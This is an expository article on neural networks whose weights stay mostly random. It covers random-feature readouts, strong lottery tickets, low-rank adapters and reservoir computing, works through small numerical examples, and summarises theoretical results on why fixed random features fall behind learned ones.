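# Fixed random networks as general learners: what can be learned when most weights are never trained

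## What does it mean to train a network whose weights stay random?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each thing the photograph could show. What the function does depends on the network's weights, which are numbers stored inside it. A toy network has a handful of weights, while a large language model has many billions. The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. Networks are usually then given full training, which adjusts every weight many times until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

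A fixed random network keeps most or all of its weights at their random starting values. It is fitted to a task by training a few other weights, choosing which random weights to keep, or learning a small correction on top of them. A computer can regenerate billions of random weights from a single number (the seed), so it doesn't need to store them. Such networks also help researchers study how much training a task needs. If a network works well with most of its weights random, then much of full training was unnecessary, at least on that task.

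### Weights, layers and gradient descent

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Fleuret points out in the course notes *Multi-Layer Perceptrons* that without a nonlinear function like this, any number of layers is equivalent to a single linear step.

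Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units (units between input and output) and one output, and give it the input (1, 2).

- The weights (1, −1) give 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- The weights (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
- The weights (−1, 1) give −1 + 2 = 1.

The last layer, or readout, has the weights (1, −0.5, 2) and no ReLU. Its answer is 0 − 0.75 + 2 = 1.25.

Suppose the right answer is 2. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. Here we can use the squared error, which is 0.75² = 0.5625. For language models, the usual loss is the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word), measured in natural-log units called nats. Lower is better. The exponential of this loss is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

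Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, it computes the slope, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope for the third readout weight is 2 × (1.25 − 2) × 1 = −1.5. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the weight rises from 2 to 2.15 and the output from 1.25 to 1.40. More steps bring the weight closer to 2.75, where the loss is zero. Full training does this to all nine weights at once, over many examples.

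The starting weights are random because units that began with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and remain copies of each other. The size of the random values matters too, because a signal that grows or shrinks a little at each layer is useless after fifty layers. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) use a common method in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the unit. For a unit with a thousand inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.045.

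### Three ways to use random weights

If the hidden weights in the example are random and fixed, there are still several ways to get from 1.25 to 2.

One approach is to train only a small part of the network, here the readout. The hidden values (0, 1.5, 1) are then random features, and raising the third readout weight to 2.75 gives the right answer. The trained part doesn't have to be at the end. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) take a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and train only the table that turns tokens into numbers and the one that turns numbers back into tokens. Everything in between stays random.

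Another option is to choose a mask, a list with one yes or no per weight. Weights marked "no" become zero, which is called pruning, and the rest keep their random values. Masking out the second hidden unit removes its contribution of −0.75 and leaves exactly 2. Researchers call a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights a strong lottery ticket, whereas an ordinary lottery ticket's weights still need training.

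The remaining option is to add a small trained correction. Adding 0.375 to the first input's weight into the third unit turns −1 into −0.625, so the unit's value becomes 1.375 and the output becomes 2.75 − 0.75 = 2. The six hidden weights form a table with three rows and two columns, and the correction is a table of the same shape with one non-zero entry. It equals the column (0, 0, 0.375) times the row (1, 0), so it is the simplest kind of low-rank adapter, a correction built as the product of two thin matrices. This saves only one number here, because the column and row hold five numbers and the table holds six. But for a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, an adapter of rank 8 (eight such column-and-row pairs added together) has 16,000 trained numbers, while the layer has a million weights. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, put such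 adapters throughout networks with random weights.

| Network | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Original random network | 1.25 | 3 |
| Third readout weight raised to 2.75 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Second hidden unit masked out | 2 | 4 |
| 0.375 added to one hidden weight | 2 | 3.75 |

All three repairs fit the training example perfectly, but the right-hand column shows that they give different outputs for an input not used in training. A single example therefore doesn't determine the output for new inputs. Fitting one number with nine weights is easy, but it is hard to fit many thousands of examples with the same few adjustments and then be right about new ones.

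Papers in this area often describe their networks as "untrained", which can be misleading. Ramanujan and colleagues start from the definition that training is "synonymous with learning the values of the weights", and their masked networks are untrained by that definition. But they give every weight a score, keep the weights with the highest scores, and fit the scores by gradient descent for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the same number they use for their ordinary trained networks.

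Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) put it more bluntly in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, where one section is headed "masking is training". In their simplest experiment, they trained a network in full, noted which weights ended up large, and went back to the random starting network and kept only those. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits where guessing scores 10%, the masked random network scored nearly 40%. When the mask also required each weight to have kept its sign during training, accuracy reached 80%. The remaining weights had their original random values, but training on the data determined which ones remained. Every method here fits something to data, so "untrained" describes only the weight values.

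### What "general-purpose" can mean

People use "general-purpose" for at least three different properties of a network, and evidence for one of them tends to get borrowed for another.

The weakest is the ability in principle to represent any function. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) prove that networks of the kind in the example, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, a result known as the universal approximation theorem. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Bernstein split machine learning into three questions: whether a network that fits the data exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. The theorem addresses only the first. It also doesn't guarantee a network of reasonable size. In the version Bernstein proves, the number of units is of the order of (L/ε)^d, where L limits how steep the function is,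 ε is the tolerated error and d is the number of inputs. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, two inputs require about a hundred units and ten inputs about ten billion. Bernstein expects real problems to have structure that reduces this number, but the theorem doesn't account for that structure.

A more useful property is that the same training procedure works for many tasks, each learned separately. Zhong and Andreas have good evidence of this for random transformers. They used one procedure to reach 100% accuracy on addition modulo 199, finding a marked item in a long sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. Each task had its own training run and trained tables, so the result was four models that each do one task.

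In the strongest sense, a general learner is a single trained model, with one set of weights, that has broad abilities. This is what people mean when they call a language model general-purpose. The separate-task results do not show that this is possible, because each new task starts with an empty trained part and can use all of it. A broad model has to fit everything into the same trained part, including many arbitrary facts that no circuit can deduce.

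In further experiments by Zhong and Andreas, random transformers did much worse than fully trained ones at modeling language and memorizing. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the random transformer had a loss of 2.64 nats (a perplexity of about 14), against 1.35 nats (about 3.9) for full training. When small transformers were trained to memorize arbitrary associations between numbers, the fully trained one learned 80.5% of them and the random one 4.5%. The random transformer had fewer trained parameters, which explains some of the gap but not most of it, because it also stored only about a seventh as much per trained parameter.

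A method that failed on parentheses and addition would be a poor candidate for anything broader, so success on them is useful. But that leaves the question about broad models open, and only testing a single random-weight model on many kinds of task could answer it.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A claim that a random network "matches full training" always means at equal something, and a good deal depends on the something.

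The obvious ways to match a random network with a fully trained one by size are to equalize total parameters or trained parameters. Hazan and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using random inner weights and rank-8 adapters. At 900 million total parameters, their model reached a loss of 3.950 nats, while full training of the same network reached 3.156, so full training does much better at equal total size. They also compared the 900-million-parameter model with a fully trained one of only 3 million parameters, reasoning that the two have a similar number of trained parameters. The small model's loss was 5.007, more than a nat worse than the random network's.

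That second comparison seems to favor the random network far too much, because it leaves out the token tables, which are also trained. The file of trained numbers for the 900-million model is 109 megabytes at two bytes per number, so it holds more than 50 million of them. A fully trained model with only 30 million parameters did better, with a loss of 3.757. Similarly, Zhong and Andreas's story model needed about 10 million trained parameters to do roughly what a fully trained network did with 0.7 million.

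Training compute has to be counted separately. In full training, each weight requires about six arithmetic operations per token: two to pass the signal forward, two to pass the error back to earlier layers, and two to calculate the weight's adjustment. If earlier layers contain trained parts, freezing a weight saves only the last two, so Hazan and colleagues estimate the saving at no more than a third. Training only the readout takes far less compute because no error has to travel back. On their hardware, the 900-million model needed 19.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 29.8 for full training, but it ran no faster. They also acknowledge that a random network has to be considerably larger to reach the same loss, which can cancel the saving on ordinary chips.

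In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, and that matching parameter counts can make a slow model look efficient. For example, reusing the same layer in a transformer reduces its parameter count but not the computation needed to run it. "The same amount of training" is also ambiguous. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares gradient-free methods and finds that their ranking depends on whether training is measured in updates, trial evaluations or elapsed time. On MNIST, one method made a hundred times as many updates as another for the same number of evaluations.

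Equal data means that both sides train on the same examples and that neither starts with weights already trained on other data. A pretrained network doesn't meet the second condition, because it was trained on a large body of data before the experiment began. Two of the nine benchmarks in Hazan and colleagues' paper use pretrained networks underneath the adapters, so their good scores are not evidence about random weights. In one of them, a flower-recognition task, replacing the pretrained weights with random ones lowered the score by about 40 percentage points.

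Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook. Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) recommends treating the procedure for choosing them as part of the method. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared variants of gradient descent for language models. They found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made the standard method up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many that newer methods had claimed over it. The best variants were at most 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned baseline, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters.

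A comparison at one size can therefore mislead even when everything else is equal. In Hazan and colleagues' runs, the gap to full training widened from 0.63 nats at 3 million parameters to 0.94 at 300 million, then narrowed to 0.79 at 900 million. Without the largest run, the results would have suggested that the gap keeps widening with size.

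## What can a random network learn if only its last layer is trained?

Training only the readout is the oldest way to use random weights. In Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine from the late 1950s, random connections fed the inputs to a layer of "association units", and learning changed only the connections from those units to the output. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, a 2008 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, traces its method back to these units. Between the perceptron and that paper, other researchers arrived at much the same design, usually because a readout takes little computation to fit and there is a formula for the best one.

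### Fitting a readout in one step

For an input x, the hidden units produce a list of values, h(x). In the small network of the previous section, h(1, 2) was (0, 1.5, 1). Since the hidden weights never change, a computer has to calculate h(x) only once for each training example. The network's answer is the weighted sum w·h(x), and training changes only the weights w.

Put the hidden values for n examples into a table H, one row per example, and the right answers into a list y. Ridge regression picks the w that minimizes

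‖Hw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ that the user sets. Without it, the readout can fit noise by playing huge positive and negative weights off against each other. Plotted against w, this sum is a bowl with a single lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. This takes one linear solve, with no learning rate to tune and no chance of getting stuck in a poor solution. For s hidden units the work is of order ns², according to *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018). Ten times as many examples therefore cost ten times as much, but ten times as many units cost a hundred times as much.

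A random hidden layer with a least-squares readout is also called an "extreme learning machine", a name Guang-Bin Huang gave it in the 2000s. The method is the one above, usually with λ set to zero. Critics complained that the idea was old, and one letter to a journal cited papers from the late 1980s that used random hidden units. Huang replied that there were subtle differences.

### A small case: exclusive or

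The exclusive-or function (XOR) takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear model ax₁ + bx₂ + c can compute it. The model's outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the correct outputs add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

Now put a layer of ReLU units in between and set each of their weights to 1 or −1 by flipping a coin. Only four kinds of unit are possible:

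| Hidden weights | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows add up to XOR, so the readout succeeds if the coin flips have produced at least one unit of each mixed kind. With k units, the chance of that is 1 − 2(3/4)ᵏ + (1/2)ᵏ, which is 12.5% for two units, 43% for four, 80% for eight and 98% for sixteen. A fully trained network can learn XOR with two units because gradient descent can turn them into the required units, but a random network must be large enough that useful units are probably already there, since training the readout only changes their weights in the output.

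The penalty affects the outputs here too. With one unit of each mixed kind, ridge regression sets both readout weights to 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.1 gives outputs of 0.91 where the right answer is 1.

In a somewhat larger example from the teaching page *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks*, a readout on random features classifies all 200 points correctly. It was fitted to those same points, so the perfect score doesn't show how well it would classify new ones. A harder problem is that the number of sign patterns doubles with each extra input. With 20 inputs there are more than a million, so a task that needs one particular pattern would need an enormous random layer. Many tasks can be solved with a mixture of whatever random units are available, and it would help to know which tasks these are.

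### Random cosines and what they converge to

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, worked out what a readout on many random units of one well-chosen kind converges to. They were trying to speed up kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a formula for similarity called the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Kernel methods can fit any function given enough data, but they use a table of similarities between all pairs of examples. With half a million examples, that table has 250 billion entries, and Rahimi and Recht wrote that training could take days.

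Their replacement starts with a random direction ω, a list of numbers from a normal distribution, as long as the input. Each direction gives two hidden units, cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x). For two inputs x and y, multiply the matching hidden values and add the results:

cos(ω·x)cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x)sin(ω·y) = cos(ω·(x − y))

The average of the right-hand side over normally distributed ω is exactly the Gaussian kernel, so an average over D random draws of ω estimates that kernel. For example, the Gaussian kernel gives two one-dimensional inputs that are 1 apart a similarity of 0.607. If three random draws of ω are 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8, their cosines are 0.955, 0.362 and 0.697, which give an estimate of 0.671 when averaged. Other distributions of ω give other kernels that depend only on x − y.

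The estimate improves as the number of directions, D, grows. For any one pair of inputs, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2), so about 1,060 directions are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability, and about 106,000 to keep it below 0.01. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, so each extra decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many directions. Keeping the error small for every pair in a region at once requires D to grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions. People often use fewer directions than such bounds suggest. The survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) describes the usual choice as more features than input dimensions but far fewer than training examples.

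Another version uses a single unit per direction, √2·cos(ω·x + b), where b is a random shift. This version is more widely used, but Sutherland (2015) points out in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* that it is noisier for the Gaussian kernel.

With a ridge readout, these features did very well on some data sets. On Adult, a classification task with 32,000 examples, 500 random directions gave 14.9% error in 9 seconds, while an exact kernel method gave 15.1% in 7 minutes. But on Forest Cover, with 522,000 examples, even 5,000 directions gave 11.6% error, against 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht matched the exact method's error by using a different kind of random unit, which indicates which cell of a randomly placed grid the input falls into. This took 25 minutes, compared with 44 hours for the exact method. Their explanation is that memorizing local detail helps on Forest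 Cover, and smooth cosines blur the detail that grids preserve.

The random features that worked on one task did badly on another, and a person fixed this by choosing a better family of features. Full training might have done some of that adapting by itself.

### What the approximation theorems promise

The universal approximation theorem in the previous section assumed that someone could choose the hidden weights. In the 2000s, Huang and his colleagues proved a version for random hidden weights. It applies to any hidden unit that is piecewise continuous and not constant, provided that networks of such units could approximate the target function if every weight were adjustable. If the hidden weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and the readout weights are right, the error goes to zero with probability one as the number of units grows.

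Like the original theorem, this one promises only that a good network exists, and it gives no number of units for a required accuracy.

*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* gives numbers, but for a smaller set of functions. Let φ(x; w) be a hidden unit with weights w and an output between −1 and 1, and let p(w) be the distribution that supplies the random weights. The theorem covers every function of the form

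f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w)

The target is a weighted combination of all possible units, and a unit can have a large weight only if random sampling is likely to produce it. The constant C measures the largest mismatch between a unit's weight and its probability of being sampled.

The main step of the proof is short. Draw K units and give each one the readout weight α(w)/(K·p(w)), so that units which were unlikely to turn up count for more. On average over the random draws, the network's output is exactly f(x). The output of any particular network is an average of K independent terms, so it strays from f(x) by an amount that shrinks like 1/√K. With probability at least 1 − δ, some readout has a root-mean-square error of at most

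(C/√K)(1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

Finding a good readout from m training examples adds a further error of order 1/√m.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula, but it can affect C, so the formula doesn't always avoid the exponential growth described in the previous section. For an error of 0.1 with 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1,600 units when C is 1, about 160,000 when C is 10, and 1.6 billion when C is 1,000. For some simple functions, no practical number of random units is enough.

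It is hard to tell from theory whether real problems have a small C, and the paper recommends experiments as the most reliable check. It compares random units with AdaBoost, a method that chooses each new unit to correct the remaining errors. In both methods, each unit tests whether one input is above a threshold. On three data sets (Adult, human activity recognition and network intrusions), the random method needed more units to be nearly as accurate as AdaBoost, but it was ten to a thousand times faster. The same sampling distribution worked for all three after each input was rescaled to the same mean and spread. This is decent evidence that the procedure works across tasks of this kind, with a separate readout for each.

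### Random filters for images

An ordinary random layer takes an image as a list of unrelated numbers, while a convolutional network is designed around some known properties of images. It applies the same small filters at every position, then pools nearby results so that small shifts in the image make little difference.

In 2009, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and Yann LeCun compared ways of setting the filters. Their networks had one or two stages of filtering, nonlinearity and pooling, followed by a trained classifier. With two stages of fixed random filters, the network correctly classified almost 63% of images in Caltech-101, which has about a hundred categories of object, so guessing would score about 1%. Training the filters, first on images without labels and then with labels, raised the score only to just over 65%.

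This held only with the right nonlinearities and pooling, so much of the performance clearly comes from the architecture. It is less clear how far the comparison applies to full training today. Caltech-101 has only about 9,000 images, which is few for learning filters, and the training method may also have been weak. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, a follow-up that Jarrett and others wrote in 2011 and posted in 2016, mentions results suggesting that pretraining on unlabeled images adds little over ordinary supervised training once the nonlinearities are right.

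Andrew Saxe and colleagues offered an explanation in 2011. They showed that certain convolutional networks with pooling respond to particular spatial frequencies, regardless of where in the image a pattern appears, even when the filters are random. Both properties are desirable in trained filters too. A single random layer of this type, with squaring before the pooling, was competitive on NORB, a set of photographs of toys from many angles. Saxe and colleagues suggested that papers report the random-weight score alongside the trained one to show what learning contributed. They also used random weights to screen candidate architectures quickly, without training each one.

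### Reservoirs, or random networks with a memory

Everything so far maps one fixed-size input to one answer. For speech, text or weather readings, a network also has to remember what came before. Herbert Jaeger's echo state networks (2001) do this with random weights, and so do the liquid state machines that Wolfgang Maass and colleagues introduced in 2002, which use simulated neurons that fire in pulses. Both go under the name of reservoir computing. The reservoir is a recurrent network, meaning that its units feed back into each other, and it updates its state h at every step:

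h(t) = (1 − a)·h(t−1) + a·tanh(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t))

Here x(t) is the current input, W and U are fixed random matrices, and tanh squashes each value to between −1 and 1. The leak rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the units change. Only the readout from h(t) to the answer is trained, again typically by ridge regression. (The random layers with low-rank adapters from the previous section resemble a reservoir that runs through depth instead of time.)

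The network's starting state is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect the answer. Jaeger called this requirement the echo state property. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) defines a network as having this property if, for any bounded sequence of inputs, exactly one state fits the whole past input, and that state doesn't depend on the initial condition.

This happens, for example, when a = 1 and W shortens every vector to at most 0.9 of its length. If two copies of the reservoir receive the same inputs but start in different states, the gap between them shrinks by at least 10% at every step, because the input term is the same in both copies and tanh never increases the difference between two numbers. After 50 steps, at most about 0.5% of the gap is left. In practice, people run the reservoir for a warm-up period first and, as *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State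 Networks* (2025) describes, discard the outputs from that period.

A reservoir loses old inputs for the same reason, but gradually. For example, in a ring of five units with no tanh, each unit might pass 0.9 of its value to the next at every step. Inputs enter at the first unit. Three steps later, an input is in the fourth unit at 0.73 of its original size, and the readout can recover it from there. After five steps, it is back at the first unit, where it mixes with the newest input, so the ring can hold about five separate inputs. *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) studies rings like this alongside random matrices that preserve length. A random matrix spreads each input over all the units, but inputs of different ages still leave different patterns, which a linear readout can separate if there are enough units.

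Researchers usually set the reservoir's memory by rescaling W to a chosen spectral radius, the factor by which each multiplication by W stretches a vector in the long run. A value just below 1 tends to work best. If it is much lower, the reservoir forgets too quickly. If it is too high, the reservoir becomes chaotic, and tiny differences in the past overwhelm the output.

Universality theorems also exist for reservoirs, but they concern rules with fading memory, in which an input matters less the older it is. This assumption suits many physical signals but describes novels poorly, because the last sentence of a novel can depend on a name from the first page.

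### Reservoirs as language models

Recent tests on text support this worry, but less strongly than one might expect. In the smallest test, Köster and Uchida (2025, *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*) trained models to predict the next character of Shakespeare from the previous 32. They compared a plain reservoir, a reservoir with a more elaborate readout and a fully trained transformer, matched by number of trained weights, up to about 155,000 each. The best test losses were 2.01 nats for the plain reservoir and 1.67 for the transformer, or per-character perplexities of about 7.5 and 5.3.

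The elaborate readout, a small trained network that computes new readout weights for every character, came close to the transformer, at 1.73 nats. But most of that model is trained. Its reservoir has only 160 units, so it has at most about 28,000 fixed weights, compared with 155,000 trained ones. The largest plain reservoir, with 2,600 units and up to 6.8 million recurrent weights, did considerably worse. Köster and Uchida also report that reservoirs train and run much faster, but their timings leave out the reservoir itself because they assume optical hardware would run it almost instantly.

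*Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) used about 100 million words and reservoirs of up to 65,536 units. Each unit had only about 32 incoming connections, to limit computation. Each had its own random leak rate, so some followed the latest word and others changed slowly. The comparison models were GPT-2 (an early OpenAI transformer) and an LSTM (a recurrent network with trained gates that control what it keeps). In the grammar test, a model chooses the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

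| Model | Trained weights | Validation loss (nats per token) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, 1,024 units | 26 million | 5.024 | 56.2% |
| Reservoir, 4,096 units | 28 million | 4.794 | 57.9% |
| Reservoir, 32,768 units | 43 million | 4.630 | 60.0% |
| Reservoir, 65,536 units | 59 million | 4.690 | 60.5% |
| GPT-2, same data | 124 million | 4.803 | 58.7% |
| LSTM, same data | 54 million | 4.120 | 67.8% |
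| GPT-2, as trained by OpenAI | 124 million | not reported | 82.2% |

The larger reservoirs beat the GPT-2 trained on the same data, probably more because that GPT-2 was undertrained than because reservoirs learn well. Every model saw the data only once, and GPT-2 seems to have been improving quickly when training stopped, since its average loss over the run was 5.667, well above its final 4.803. OpenAI's version of the same network, trained on far more text, scored 82.2% on grammar.

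The LSTM is a better comparison, since it is also recurrent, is similar in size, and was trained with the same single pass through the data. It beat the best reservoir by half a nat. Scaling up seemed unlikely to close that gap. Making the reservoir 64 times larger raised its grammar score by only about four points, and its loss got slightly worse at the largest size. Ueda and colleagues suspect that the largest models needed more training.

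Other projects add a reservoir to a model that is otherwise trained. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) attaches one to pretrained transformers to carry information from one pass to the next, so the transformer's knowledge of language comes from ordinary training. In *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025) trained language models from scratch on 15 billion tokens. Their baseline is a recurrent model with 374 million weights, whose weight matrices contain only −1, 0 and 1. The more radical of their two variants had a loss of 3.153 nats, compared with 2.995 for the baseline, and averaged 39.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.3%. It took 9.9% less time to train, partly because of more efficient code.

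Only 4 million of that variant's 303 million weights are fixed, but this count understates how much of the network is random, because every layer reuses the same fixed matrices. In each layer's recurrent block, the matrices that process the incoming signal and control the gates are all random, and only the output matrix is trained. The rest of the network, including the feed-forward blocks and the token tables, is fully trained and can adapt to whatever the random parts produce, whereas in a plain reservoir only the readout can adapt.

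## Why do fixed random features fall behind learned ones?

In the exclusive-or example of the previous section, a random layer worked once it was large enough to contain the right units by chance. With more inputs, the layer must be much larger, because its units are drawn without regard to the task.

### Random directions in high dimensions

A hidden unit computes w·x, so it responds only to the input's position along one direction, w. Suppose the right answer depends on the input's position along a particular direction, v. If w and v both have length 1, their overlap is the dot product w·v, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The squared overlaps of w with the d axes add up to 1, so for a random w each averages 1/d, and a typical overlap is 1/√d, which is 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.01 at d = 10,000.

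Much larger overlaps are extremely rare. At d = 100, about one random direction in 20 million has an overlap above 0.5 with v. At d = 10,000, the probability is less than 10^-600.

A readout can still combine many weakly useful units. Suppose the target is a linear function v·x in d dimensions and the units are linear too. The readout can then produce any direction in the subspace spanned by r random units, and v's projection onto that subspace has r/d of v's squared length on average. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that with r ≤ d/2 the squared error is almost certain to be at least 1/4, where predicting zero gives 1. An exact fit takes d random units but only one trained unit.

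For nonlinear targets, the number of random units needed grows much faster. A general quadratic function of 100 inputs has about 5,000 coefficients, and a general cubic about 177,000. Random units are spread evenly over all directions, so fitting a cubic along v requires enough units to fit cubics along every other direction too. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise for smooth random units and unlimited data. If the d inputs vary equally in all directions and the number of units is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), the readout recovers the part of the target with degree ℓ or less, and almost nothing of the rest.

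Suppose the target is itself one ReLU unit, with weights of length 1 and no bias (a constant added before the ReLU). For normally distributed inputs, the target's linear part accounts for 73% of the variance in its output, its quadratic part for 23%, its cubic part for none and its fourth-degree part for 2%. At d = 100, a few thousand random units would therefore give a rough fit, with an error between 27% and 3%. Getting well below 3% takes more than d⁴ units, or 100 million, which is impractical.

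### A single neuron that random features can't match

Yehudai and Shamir show how bad this can get. Their inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the target is one ReLU unit, max(0, w*·x + b*), where w* has length d³ and b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. The features f₁, …, f_r can be almost anything, including the outputs of deep random networks, as long as they don't depend on the target and aren't themselves exponentially large. The theorem states that for some such target, with high probability over the draw of the features, a readout with weights u₁, …, u_r can have a mean squared error of 1/50 or less only if

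r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of units or the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with d.

The proof starts with a triangle wave, which rises and falls at regular intervals as w·x increases. About 6d² ReLU units with the same w and different biases add up to such a wave. Waves along nearly perpendicular directions are nearly uncorrelated, and in high dimensions almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The average squared correlation between any fixed function and a wave in a random direction is therefore exponentially small. A sum of r features with moderate weights can't fit these waves well either, unless r is exponentially large. If the features could fit every ReLU unit well, adding up those fits would fit the waves too, so there must be a ReLU unit that the features can't fit well.

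In contrast, gradient descent can learn a single ReLU unit on such inputs fairly easily, although the existing proofs mostly cover units without a bias. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, a 2019 paper, gives the number of examples needed as about d log d for a unit whose weight vector has length 1. For a broad class of kernel methods, the error stays above zero even when the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d.

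However, the theorem is about very precise approximation. At d = 100, w*·x is typically about a million in size, so with a bias near zero, a squared error of 1/50 is less than one part in ten trillion of the output's variance. The exponential requirement applies to that level of accuracy, and the 3% error above is much easier to reach.

Yehudai and Shamir suspected that the condition on the readout weights was unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) confirmed this for squared error, so the number of features must be exponential whatever the readout weights are.

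### Parities, which trained networks can find

Parity extends exclusive-or to more inputs. If each input bit is 1 or −1, a parity is the product of a chosen subset of the bits. There are 2ⁿ parities of n bits, and on random inputs no two are correlated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. A readout on D fixed features can produce only a D-dimensional space of functions. Adding up the fraction of each parity that lies in this space gives at most D, so the features capture at most D/2ⁿ of a parity on average. For 20 bits, capturing an average of 90% takes more than 940,000 features.

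This limit applies to squared error. Classification only requires the output to have the right sign. Kamath and colleagues show that proving a comparably strong general bound for classification would solve a long-standing problem about the size of simple circuits.

Gradient descent also struggles with parities of many bits, but it does better on sparse ones, which depend on only k of the n bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible parities, so by the same argument fixed features need about 24,700 dimensions to capture 90% of each on average. Networks with as few as ten ReLU units, or roughly 320 weights, reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. Not every run succeeded, but at least a fifth did at the best learning rate.

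Accuracy stayed close to chance for most of training, then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that gradient descent had been gradually strengthening the weights on the relevant bits before the error visibly fell.

The trained network is small, but finding it takes a number of steps that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. Known lower bounds show that gradient methods can't do much better on noisy data. So these experiments show that learning features saves units more than it saves computation. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarizes a case, found by Daniely and Malach in 2020, where training also takes little computation. Some of their inputs are skewed so that the relevant bits stand out in the gradient. A two-layer network then reaches a small error with a number of units and steps polynomial in n. Any kernel method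 of polynomial size has a hinge loss (a common classification loss) of at least 1/3, where always outputting zero gives 1.

All of these separations assume a particular input distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removes that assumption. The targets are ORs of m ANDs, where each AND takes its own block of m² bits as input. The network takes one gradient step on its hidden layer, using only the sign of each partial derivative, and then trains its readout. For any input distribution, it reaches a chosen error in time exponential in m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Fixed features that represent every target exactly need a number of dimensions exponential in m.

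This settles a question of principle but matters little for networks of practical size. If all unknown constants are 1, the logarithmic factors outweigh the advantage until m is in the tens of millions. The comparison also allows the network some errors but requires the fixed features to make none. Kamath and colleagues had already found a class, also built from ANDs on separate inputs, that takes exponentially more features to represent exactly than to approximate with random ones.

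### The neural tangent kernel

Training every weight doesn't guarantee feature learning. If each weight moves only a tiny distance, the network's output changes almost linearly with the weights, with slopes fixed by their random starting values.

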